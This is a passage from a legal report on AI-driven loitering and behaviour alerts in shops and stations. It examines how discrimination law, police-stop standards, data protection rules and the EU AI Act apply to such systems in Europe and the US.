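A company may also take a risk by saying that nobody knows why its model behaves as it does. In EU law, once a claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that ethnic origin played no part, which it might be unable to do if it cannot explain the model's scores. The claimant would still need to produce those facts first, and someone whom a guard has approached once without explanation has very few of them.

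The most practical objection to treating the use of a proxy as direct discrimination is that it removes the justification defence. Suppose a model's headscarf penalty helped it catch thieves in a particular shop. If the penalty is direct discrimination, the shop cannot defend it by showing how many thefts it prevented. The Court of Justice accepted a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it ruled out the use of sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. For headscarves, losing the defence seems reasonable, since the alternative is to let a shop treat Muslim women as suspects whenever the statistics support it.

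Treating looser proxies as direct discrimination could do more harm than good. For example, a station's model might learn to look for people who stand still near the platform edge. If a court considered this behaviour inseparable from a protected characteristic, the operator could not justify using the model by the lives it had saved, although it might argue that sending someone to help is not worse treatment. Judges who anticipate such cases have a reason to keep the "inextricable link" narrow and to treat most learned proxies as indirect discrimination, where they can weigh the benefits against the harm.

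## When unequal effects alone are unlawful

In the EU and the UK, a ten-minute limit on waiting can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the operator never meant to target anyone. US federal law once applied a similar approach to employers and recipients of federal money, but the government has been abandoning it since 2025.

### The ten-minute rule, step by step

The EU's Race Equality Directive and section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 use nearly the same test. The claimant must identify a neutral rule or practice and show that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The operator must then show that the rule or practice serves a legitimate aim and that less harmful means would not achieve that aim.

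In a hypothetical case, a shopping centre's software alerts a guard when anyone spends ten minutes in the entrance hall. The guard asks what the person is doing and tells them to leave if they aren't shopping. A Black woman who was sheltering there while waiting for her bus decides to sue.

She can easily identify the neutral rule because the limit is the same for everyone. The law also covers unwritten practices, so a threshold that a model has learned would probably count. A guard's one-off decision to question her would not count unless guards there generally act that way.

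To show a group disadvantage, she has to compare everyone the rule applies to, which means all visitors to the hall, not only those the software flagged. If the groups' stays differed as in the earlier calculation, the limit would flag 19% of one group and 8% of the other. The disadvantage doesn't have to be severe. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian electricity case, the EU's Court of Justice held that "particular" disadvantage means only that the rule especially affects people of a certain ethnic origin. Being told to leave is clearly a disadvantage. An alert that the guard ignores is a harder case, although the *Slagelse* judgment accepted a raised risk of harm as worse treatment.

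The woman doesn't have to explain why Black visitors stay longer, whether the reason is buses, crowded homes or something else. The UK Supreme Court settled this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before promotion, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to find the reason, but the court held that it was enough to show that the test caused the disadvantage. A claimant against the shopping centre therefore needs figures on who triggers alerts.

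She does have to show that she suffered the same disadvantage as the group. In *Essop*, the Home Office could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test. If the software had confused the woman with someone else and she had waited only two minutes, the centre could argue that a tracking error, not the ten-minute limit, caused her alert. Since 2024, British law has also allowed a white passenger waiting for the same bus to bring a claim if the rule disadvantages Black visitors and the passenger suffered the same disadvantage.

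The centre will probably say that it wants to prevent theft and protect its staff. These aims are legitimate, but the centre also needs evidence that the limit serves them. It needs more than a manager's belief that thieves hang around, just as CHEZ could not simply assert that everyone knew people in the district stole electricity. Saving money is not enough by itself, so the centre could not rely only on the cost of hiring more guards.

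Most of the argument would be about whether the centre could have used less harmful means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule produced 2,000 alerts in three months, and ten of them led guards to a theft or an assault. Suppose also that a limit applied only in the evening, and only near the jeweller's, would have produced 300 alerts and caught eight of the ten incidents. The wider rule would then have exposed 1,698 more people to a guard's questions to catch two more incidents. The centre could reply that the narrower rule is less effective, and the court would have to weigh those two incidents against the burden on everyone else.

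The court could also look at how the guard responds. If the guard offered help instead of telling people to leave, the same limit would do much less harm.

Disabled visitors to a British shopping centre can often claim discrimination without group statistics. A business that serves the public must plan reasonable adjustments in advance. If it knows or should know that someone is disabled, it must also be able to justify treating them badly because of something that results from the disability, such as needing to rest. A man with a walking stick could base a claim on his own treatment if a guard ordered him off a bench.

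### Griggs and the American retreat

The American doctrine began with Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina that had confined its Black employees to its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, from new employees who wanted to work in other departments. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas, hired under the old rules, were doing the same jobs well.

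In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Duke Power's job requirements were unlawful because they excluded Black workers and were unrelated to the jobs, regardless of the company's intent. Congress wrote this doctrine into the job discrimination law through the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

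That law protects workers, not passengers or people stopped by police. The closest equivalent for them was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, as many police forces and transport operators do. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but from the 1960s federal regulations also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect.

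In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. The court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After the ruling, a passenger who objected to the effects of a loitering alert could only complain to a federal agency and hope that it would act.

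An executive order of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. The Department of Justice (2025) then repealed the parts of its Title VI rules that generally banned methods with a discriminatory effect and banned choosing sites for facilities where the choice had that effect. The repeal took effect on 10 December 2025, the day it was published, and the department did not invite public comment first.

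The repeal may have changed little in practice. The Justice Department described its enforcement of the effects rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It made about 5,900 awards in the 2023 financial year alone, but had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews in the five years to 2024. It did not record how many concerned only effects. Still, a police force that buys loitering software with a department grant no longer has to consider whether a complaint about unequal effects alone could put the grant at risk.

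Other departments have since followed. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) repealed its effects rules in June, which removes the same federal check on the public transport operators it funds. The Education Department repealed its own in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. The courts are also limiting the remaining rules. *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI effects requirements against Louisiana entities.

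The administration has also turned to employment, where the doctrine began. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) interpretation of disparate impact under the job discrimination law is unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had submitted a plan to the White House for review that would withdraw its decades-old guidelines. The opinion does not change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law.

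### States that still look at effects

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the Justice Department. Its Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, five days after the federal repeal. They cover shops and other places open to the public, as well as employers, landlords, lenders and police.

The rules would let the woman in the entrance hall bring much the same claim as in Britain, with one important difference in who has to prove what:

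| What someone has to prove | EU and UK | New Jersey shops |
|---|---|---|
| The rule disadvantages a protected group | Claimant | Claimant |
| The rule serves a good enough aim | Operator | Operator |
| Whether a less harmful means would do | Operator must rule it out | Claimant must show that one exists |

The operator's aim must be a "core interest" directly related to what the organisation does, and the rule must achieve that aim. A shopping centre could easily meet the first requirement with theft prevention, but it would need evidence for the second. A claimant can also challenge a rule before the operator switches it on, if the operator has approved or announced it and there is evidence of its likely effect.

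Some provisions address situations similar to camera surveillance. If a policy relies on a vendor's system, the operator must take reasonable steps to make sure the system complies with the law. Police patrols or checkpoints in particular areas may have a disparate impact on people who live, work or spend time there, and cameras arguably could too. A ban on head coverings may disadvantage religious customers. A business such as a restaurant can avoid this by granting exceptions on request, but a customer cannot request one if her headscarf triggers an alert that she never hears about.

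The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a shop that uses face recognition to keep out former shoplifters. If the software produces more false matches for customers in religious headwear, the shop may be liable, even if another company built the software and the shop doesn't understand how it works. Whether the shop tested the software for bias can be evidence. The same reasoning should apply to behaviour alerts.

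A few other places allow claims based on unequal effects alone outside employment. Illinois lets people sue state and local government, including police, over methods that have a racially discriminatory effect. California prohibits such effects in programmes that the state runs or funds, but its main discrimination law for businesses generally requires intent. Under local laws in New York City and Washington, DC, shops can be liable for unequal effects even if they didn't intend them.

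These laws may also face a constitutional challenge. If a court accepted that liability for effects pushes organisations into unlawful racial balancing, its reasoning would threaten New Jersey's rules as well as federal ones. The executive order told the Attorney General to look for constitutional grounds for challenging state laws.

### What a watched shopper can do elsewhere

A shopper in a state without an effects rule has few options. The federal public accommodations law, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers restaurants but not most shops, though it may cover a department store with a café inside. Courts have not settled whether Title II prohibits unintended unequal effects. Most states have their own public accommodations laws, but some, including Texas and Georgia, have no general one that covers race.

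Disability is an exception. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers shops and shopping centres, and prohibits methods that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. A disabled shopper whose slow walk keeps triggering alerts could therefore sue under federal law without proving intent. Private claimants under this part of the act can get an order to change the practice, but not damages.

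For a race claim, the shopper is left with section 1981, the 1866 law on contracts. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires the claimant to show four things: membership of a protected class, discriminatory intent, a protected activity such as trying to buy something, and interference with that activity. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court added that the claimant must show that the interference would not have happened but for race.

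*Gregory v. Dillard's* shows how little protection this gives against being watched. Black customers of a department store in Columbia, Missouri, said staff often announced a special security code when they came in and then followed them closely. *Racism on Aisle Two* (Bayless and Wang, 2011) describes their complaint that they were, in effect, entering a different store from white shoppers. The evidence before the Eighth Circuit panel that first heard the appeal was unusually strong because it included testimony from former employees as well as shoppers.

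The trial judge in *Gregory v. Dillard's, Inc* dismissed the claims of 11 plaintiffs because they had not alleged any treatment "other than being followed or subjected to surveillance". An Eighth Circuit panel reversed part of the decision in 2007, but the full court upheld the dismissal of all the section 1981 claims in 2009. It held that watching customers because of their race did not by itself interfere with a purchase. The dissent objected that the majority was treating some racial harassment as "legally tolerable to facilitate modern retailing". The court left the plaintiffs free to refile their claims under Missouri's civil rights law.

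Courts disagree about how much interference is enough. Bayless and Wang found that no court had treated general browsing as a protected activity, and the Seventh Circuit requires the actual loss of a contract. The Sixth Circuit accepted in *Christian v. Wal-Mart* (2001) that serving someone in a "markedly hostile" manner can be enough. Results have been hard to predict even within the Eighth Circuit. In 2007 a trial court there, the Northern District of Iowa, rejected a customer's claim because the manager had encouraged her to keep shopping despite an employee's discriminatory conduct. Days later, the Eighth Circuit itself allowed a suit over an assistant who had refused to serve a Black couple and used a racial slur.

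A camera alert makes each of these difficulties worse. The shopper may be browsing, and can usually still pay and leave. They may never learn that the software flagged them, whereas the customers in *Gregory* saw the staff who followed them. If a vendor's model learned the pattern from footage, there may be no one whose intent the shopper can prove.

Regulators can sometimes challenge unequal effects in cases that customers cannot bring themselves. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that produced disproportionate false alarms about Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The chain had to stop using the system, according to New Jersey's guidance. The commission did not have to prove that Rite Aid had meant to discriminate.

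### Should there be liability without intent?

Supporters of liability for effects focus on the harm to the person affected. In *Lehman v. Toys 'R' Us* (1993), New Jersey's Supreme Court reasoned that unintentional discrimination may be less blameworthy but "is not necessarily less harmful in its effects". The woman waiting for her bus has to go out into the rain whether the centre's managers disliked Black visitors or never thought about them.

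An effects test can also remove barriers that serve no purpose. Duke Power lost little by dropping a diploma requirement that did not identify better workers. If ten-minute stays don't predict theft, a shopping centre that drops its limit would lose only useless alerts. The test can catch deliberate discrimination even when the claimant can't prove intent. The Justice Department acknowledged this benefit when it repealed its rules, but thought the drawbacks outweighed it.

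The department objects mainly that the threat of liability makes organisations think about race. An organisation may have to pay for an investigation to learn whether its rule has unequal results, and it may then adjust its decisions to produce the right racial totals. The department also considers the racial categories used in these comparisons arbitrary. These concerns have some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared a lawsuit over the low scores of Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results discriminated against the mostly white candidates who had done well.

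Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the Office of Legal Counsel's version of the argument. In the abstract of their reply, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they say the office mischaracterises how the standard of proof works. An unequal result is only the first step in a disparate impact case. An employer with a good reason for its rule can keep it unless an alternative would serve the same purpose with less harm.

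The objection about racial balancing applies more strongly to promotions than to camera alerts. New Haven had a fixed number of promotions, so giving one to one candidate meant denying it to another. When a shopping centre restricts its alert to the area near the jeweller's, nobody loses a place, and the new rule applies equally to every visitor. The objection would be fair if the centre set a longer time limit for Black visitors than for white ones, but that would be direct discrimination, which an effects test doesn't require.

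A better objection is that the centre did not create the difference in how long people wait and isn't responsible for who owns a car. An effects test can make a small business pay for lawyers and statistics because of inequality elsewhere, even when its rule turns out to be justified. That expense is a good reason to require solid evidence of a disadvantage before the business has to justify its rule, but a weaker reason to excuse a rule that the business can't show to be useful.

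### The claimant's evidence and the vendor's data

To begin a claim, the woman in the entrance hall needs to know what share of Black visitors the software flagged and what share of other visitors it flagged. She knows only about her own alert. In New Jersey she would need "empirical evidence", which other people's stories can supplement but not replace. She could use census data or a survey of bus passengers, but figures on who uses buses do not establish who triggers alerts in one hall.

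The vendor or the centre holds the best evidence, including the alert log, the clips, the settings and any changes to them, and records of what staff did after each alert. The evidence also has to cover visitors who triggered no alert, because whether 60 alerts about Black visitors is a high number depends on how many Black visitors came in. A system that saves only its alerts discards the information needed for that comparison. The records will rarely state anyone's ethnicity, so someone would also have to estimate it from the footage.

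EU law gives claimants some help when a company withholds such information. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements under a system that its staff could not understand, and men earned nearly 7% more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a company's refusal to disclose anything could count against it. To rely on *Danfoss*, a claimant against the shopping centre would still need figures showing that its system affects a protected group worse than others.

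In the US, the Justice Department's repeal left in place a rule that organisations it funds should have racial and ethnic data available on who benefits from their programmes. Both the department and private claimants can use unequal results as evidence of intent. The data rule was not written for camera alerts, and few police forces are likely to record the race of everyone their software did not flag.

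A claimant also has to act before the data are deleted. A British shopper has six months to start a claim over a service, but many operators delete ordinary footage after about a month. By the time she finds a lawyer, the only clip left may be the one of her own alert, if the shop kept it as evidence against her.

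## Police powers, data protection and AI law

A claim about unequal effects requires figures on many people, which a person flagged by a camera rarely has. Under the laws on police stops and personal data, one person's case can be enough, because a court can decide without comparing groups whether an officer had grounds for a particular stop, or whether a shop could lawfully analyse its footage at all.

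### What US police need before a stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, but a brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime.

The Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in total. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and found guns. The Court upheld the search. Walking past a window once is innocent, but the repetition gave the detective specific grounds for suspicion.

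A dwell-time alert usually contains much less. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), police stopped a man in an alley in an area known for drugs. The Court found no reasonable suspicion, because he was behaving no differently from other pedestrians there. Waiting ten minutes near a bus stop would probably not create reasonable suspicion either, for the same reason.

In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the stop of a man who ran when he saw police cars in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. It held that being in a high-crime area does not justify a stop by itself, but that nervous, evasive behaviour is a relevant factor. Justice Stevens objected that innocent people may also run, especially members of minorities who believe that contact with police is dangerous. Similarly, an innocent shopper may look nervous because guards have followed them before.

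Clothing can help police find a suspect, but it is not evidence of a crime. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful, because an accurate description of someone's shirt does not show that the caller knows about a crime.

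Police can avoid these limits if a driver breaks a traffic rule. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington, DC, became suspicious of two young Black men whose car waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When the car turned without signalling, the officers stopped it and saw drugs. The Court unanimously held that officers' real motives don't matter under the Fourth Amendment if they have probable cause to believe that the driver committed an offence. The officers therefore never had to show that the long wait was suspicious. A driver who suspects a racial motive has to prove it in an equal protection claim.

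The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so it doesn't apply to shop guards. State laws usually let shops briefly detain people they reasonably suspect of theft.

### Ethnicity as one factor among several

In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Border Patrol had stopped a car only because its occupants looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held that this did not justify the stop, since many citizens also look Mexican, but that apparent Mexican ancestry could be one relevant factor. The Court also listed dress and haircut among the factors officers may consider. Chacón (2025), in *Whose Common Sense*, objects that relying on such factors can amount to nothing more than racial profiling. If an officer associates a haircut with Mexicans, counting both the haircut and the person's ethnicity counts ethnicity twice.

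The US Supreme Court case *Noem v. Pedro Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) concerned immigration stops in Los Angeles. From June 2025, immigration agents raided car washes, bus stops and the car parks where day labourers wait for work. A district judge found that they were stopping people based solely on four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, the type of place, and the type of work. In July she barred stops based only on these factors. On 8 September the Supreme Court suspended her order during the appeal and gave no reasons.

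Justice Kavanaugh, explaining his own vote for the suspension, cited a government estimate that about 10% of people in the region were there illegally. He wrote that many of them come from Mexico or Central America, gather in certain places to find work and speak little English. He thought these circumstances together could justify a brief stop, but ethnicity alone could not.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two others, answered that a set of facts cannot justify a stop if it describes "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. Nearly 47% of the district's residents identify as Hispanic or Latino. She added that ethnicity and language often go together, so relying on both is no different from relying on ethnicity alone.

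The two percentages give an idea of how weak the ethnic cue is. Even if everyone in the district illegally were Latino, they would make up 10 of every 47 Latino residents, or 21%. Chacón notes that about a third of unauthorised immigrants nationally come from Asia, Europe and Africa. If that held in Los Angeles, the share would be about 14%. Reasonable suspicion doesn't require an officer to be right more often than not, so neither figure is automatically too low. The other factors could also raise the share, but Kavanaugh cited no evidence of how much.

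His second reason would also affect people flagged by cameras. Someone who wants a court to forbid future stops must show that they are likely to be stopped again, and he thought the plaintiffs could not. Sotomayor pointed out that they worked at the kinds of places agents kept returning to, including a car wash raided four times in nine days. A commuter who passes the same camera every morning could make Sotomayor's argument more easily than a tourist flagged once.

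Kavanaugh's opinion is not binding precedent, and a footnote he wrote in *Trump v. Illinois* in December 2025 is hard to reconcile with it. The footnote states that officers must not base immigration stops inside the country on race or ethnicity, which is consistent with his earlier opinion only if "based on" means "based solely on". In the same month, a federal judge in Washington, DC, ruled in *Escobar Molina v. Department of Homeland Security* that agents there could not make immigration arrests without a warrant unless they had probable cause to believe the person was in the country illegally and likely to escape. That ruling limits arrests, which have always required stronger grounds than stops.

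### Stricter rules in Europe

European law gives ethnicity much less room as a supporting factor. In England and Wales, the official code on stop and search forbids officers to use a person's race or religion as a reason for a search, even in combination with other factors, unless they are looking for a suspect of that description. The code also rules out stereotypes about which groups commit crime. (In some areas, senior officers can temporarily authorise searches without suspicion.)

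*Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a stop based on demeanour. In 2015, police at Zurich's main station checked Mohamed Wa Baile, a Black Swiss citizen on his way to work. The officer said that Wa Baile had looked away. He refused to identify himself and was fined. A Zurich court later found no objective reason for the check, but left open whether his skin colour had played a part. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to investigate this properly and had not rebutted the presumption that the check was discriminatory. A court may well suspect another motive when police justify a stop with a reason as weak as an averted gaze.

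The Dutch border police openly used ethnicity as one of several indicators in choosing which travellers to check. A court in The Hague accepted the practice in 2021, but the appeal court prohibited it in February 2023. It reasoned that ethnicity is not an objective sign of nationality and that such checks make Dutch citizens feel that they don't belong. The appeal court forbade roughly what Kavanaugh was prepared to allow. But its order concerned ethnicity itself, so anyone challenging a profile like the one in Roermond, which was built on routes and rental cars, would also have to argue that it selects people by origin.

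### Whether an alert can justify a stop

In September 2025 a police officer stopped Grace Knowles, a Virginian on a road trip, as she drove from New Orleans towards Florida. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) gives her account. The officer first said she had spent too long in the left lane, but later told her that a scan of her number plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. He had doubted she had been to New Orleans because the system showed no sightings there, though a gap in the records may only mean she had not passed a camera.

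Stanley concludes that software had judged her travels suspicious. The officer could also have reached that view himself by looking at the map, so her story does not establish whether software made the judgement. The technology does exist, however. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that Flock has advertised a feature called "Multi-State Insights".

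The case of Alek Schott, a Texan who sells oilfield supplies, is better documented. He drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs for work and returned the next day. A sheriff's deputy stopped him, saying he had drifted over a lane line. Dashcam footage showed that he hadn't, and Stanley reports that the deputy later admitted this. According to Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025), the deputy had received information from a WhatsApp group in which state and federal officers discussed suspicious vehicles, and testified that federal agents "watch travel patterns on the highway".

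A federal jury sided with Schott in 2026. Schott had not broken a traffic rule, so the deputy lacked the excuse that protected the officers in *Whren*. Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, which sues over government abuses, say the county stopped thousands of other drivers in the same way. A jury verdict sets no precedent, so it does not settle whether a travel pattern could ever be enough to justify a stop.

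The Supreme Court has not decided whether a behaviour alert can supply reasonable suspicion, but it has considered profiles and databases. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents at Honolulu airport stopped a nervous man who had paid for his tickets with $2,100 in cash, travelled under another name and spent only 48 hours in Miami. The Court upheld the stop because of these facts and treated his resemblance to a drug-courier profile as irrelevant. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), it upheld an officer's stop of a truck after a database check showed that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, a specific fact that would make it an offence for the owner to drive.

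By analogy, an alert should help justify a stop only to the extent that the facts it contains do. If a clip shows a shopper slipping razors into a sleeve, an officer who watches it has good grounds for a stop. An alert that someone has stood in one place for ten minutes gives an officer only that fact, which *Brown* suggests is too little. A score without supporting facts is weaker still, because a judge cannot tell whether it reflects repeated trips past a shop window, as in *Terry*, or a headscarf.

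Police might be able to justify relying on a software score if its past alerts were accurate enough, just as they can with a reliable informant. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one driver in 1,000 is carrying drugs, and that software flags half of these drivers and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 drivers, it flags 50 who are carrying drugs and 999 who aren't, so fewer than 5% of its alerts are correct. Courts have never set a minimum percentage, and an officer could add other facts. But a police force cannot show that the score has a good record if it does not record what happens after each alert.

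Often no judge will consider the alert, because an officer can follow a flagged car until the driver makes a mistake, then give that mistake as the reason for the stop. Stanley reports that police have names for stops that conceal their real reason, such as "whisper stops" and "intel stops". If the officer's report mentions only the mistake, such as driving in the left lane, the driver's lawyer may never learn that there was an alert to challenge.

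Officers can check for some errors before they act, such as a misread license plate, but they have no equivalent check for a claim that someone's travels look suspicious. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes a Flock camera in Arkansas that misread a plate, after which officers held a couple at gunpoint while their baby sat in the car. Comparing the plate with the alert could have revealed the mistake.

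Drivers may be able to challenge the collection of data on their movements rather than the stop itself. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* argues for extending the *Chatrie* ruling on phone location history so that police need a warrant to search plate records. Courts may not accept the comparison for a handful of sightings, because a phone reveals far more than a car does.

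### When footage becomes sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers video of identifiable people. It sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, but not sex or age. A company may process sensitive data only under one of a few exceptions. Preventing theft is a legitimate interest, which can justify processing other personal data, but it is not one of these exceptions.

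In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that data "revealing" sensitive information include data from which it can be inferred. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to publish declarations that named their spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but the court treated the published data as sensitive because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court added that neither the company's purpose nor the accuracy of the inference matters. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though customers might be buying for someone else.

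Under these rulings, a video of a woman in a headscarf could count as data revealing religion, and a video of a man in a wheelchair as data revealing health. Nearly every shop camera would then record sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a narrower view in its 2020 guidelines on video. Under the guidelines, footage of a person in a wheelchair becomes sensitive if the operator uses it to infer something about the person's health, not merely because it shows the wheelchair.

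The disagreement resembles the one between proxy capacity and proxy use. The court looks mainly at what someone could infer from the data, while the board looks mainly at what the operator does with them. If software labels people with "headscarf" or "white cane" and lets staff search for those labels, the data are sensitive under both approaches, because the operator has extracted the revealing detail and made it usable. Dwell time alone would not be sensitive under either approach, but a record that someone spends ten minutes in a station's prayer room every day could be.

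A cue that only weakly indicates a group is harder to classify. The court accepted some uncertainty in *Lindenapotheke* but gave no percentage. A court seems very unlikely to treat every hooded top as data on race.

A shop could hardly rely on consent. Nacera Bekhat of the French data protection authority, CNIL, made this point in an interview whose title quotes her, Baqué's *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented* (2025). The GDPR also has an exception for information that people have clearly made public, but under the board's guidelines, simply coming into view of a camera does not count as doing so.

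Even if the data aren't sensitive, people have some protection against automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score was itself such a decision when a bank relied heavily on it to refuse loans. If guards nearly always remove whoever the software flags, a customer could argue that the software is in effect making the decision. That argument would be weak if guards watched the clip and often ignored alerts.

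Police come under a separate EU directive. It allows them to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight on others that it classes as high-risk. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses relevant here.

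Three bans come close to the cues in this report, but each has gaps:

| Banned | Not covered by the ban |
|---|---|
| Sorting individuals by race, religion or certain other traits inferred from biometric data | Sorting by sex, age or disability; labelling clothes |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring the emotions of shoppers or passengers |
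| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or their personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |

The AI Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces and gait can qualify, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude clothes and accessories, including those that best reveal religion, such as scarves and crosses. The Act's ban on biometric categorisation also applies only to systems that deduce a trait such as religion. A model that has learned to give headscarf wearers higher suspicion scores without classifying anyone as Muslim would probably fall outside the ban.

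The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Because this includes intentions, it could cover software marketed as predicting theft from body movements. Detecting a gesture alone does not count, so the definition probably excludes a detector that reports a hand moving from a shelf to a pocket, but it covers one that looks for nervous customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a supermarket or bank may use emotion recognition to spot a likely robber, provided that the system doesn't monitor employees and has enough safeguards. Emotion recognition is still high-risk, so its makers will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. Operators must also tell people when they are exposed to it, but the Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting crime.

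The recitals to the Act, explaining the ban on crime prediction, list traits that should not be enough to judge someone, including nationality, place of residence and type of car. Roermond's points system used several of these. Its supporters could answer that it also considered routes and links to earlier crimes, and that officers decided whom to stop. Because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personal traits, it is easy to avoid by including even one fact about actual conduct, though the system would then usually be classed as high-risk. The ban applies mainly to police and those acting for them, so it is unlikely to cover a shop protecting its own stock.

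A simple loitering timer may fall largely outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI does not cover rules that people write and software executes. The model that detects and tracks people is AI, but the 60-second limit for treating someone as suspicious is a human-written rule.

### France and shop software

France has debated the legality of behaviour detection more thoroughly than most countries. In 2022 CNIL took the position that adding analysis software to a camera changes the nature of the surveillance. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) explains that, in streets and some places open to the public, only a specific law can authorise the most intrusive uses, especially by authorities looking for offences. Even a less intrusive system needs a legal text if people cannot effectively object to the analysis, and they rarely can when cameras analyse everyone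 who walks past. CNIL is more lenient about anonymous statistics, such as counting passengers to show which metro carriages are least full.

Paul Midy, the deputy behind a bill to legalise the software, told a parliamentary committee that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops already used it "even if it is not totally authorised" (Midy, 2026, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*). He said that it cut theft by 20 to 50%, and that theft could cost small shops up to 4% of their sales, when their average margin was 2%.

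CNIL examined Veesion's software and did not find convincing evidence that the advantage to shopkeepers outweighed the harm from a large number of false alerts, according to *Amendement n° 11* (Chatelain, Regol and colleagues, 2026). *Surveillance or safeguard* (Lewis Silkin, 2025) reports that CNIL also objected in 2025 to cameras that estimate customers' ages, which it found neither necessary nor proportionate.

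The National Assembly adopted Midy's bill on 16 February 2026. The text sent to the upper house, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), would allow a trial until 31 December 2027 in shops particularly exposed to theft. Its main safeguards are:

- The software may only look, in real time, for events that a government decree lists in advance.
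- It may not use face recognition or biometric data, or link its results to other personal data.
- An alert may not by itself be the basis for a decision about anyone.
- Training data must be representative and allow developers to find and prevent bias.
- The local prefect, who represents the state, must authorise each use and publish the reasons.
- The shop must keep a register of what staff did after alerts.

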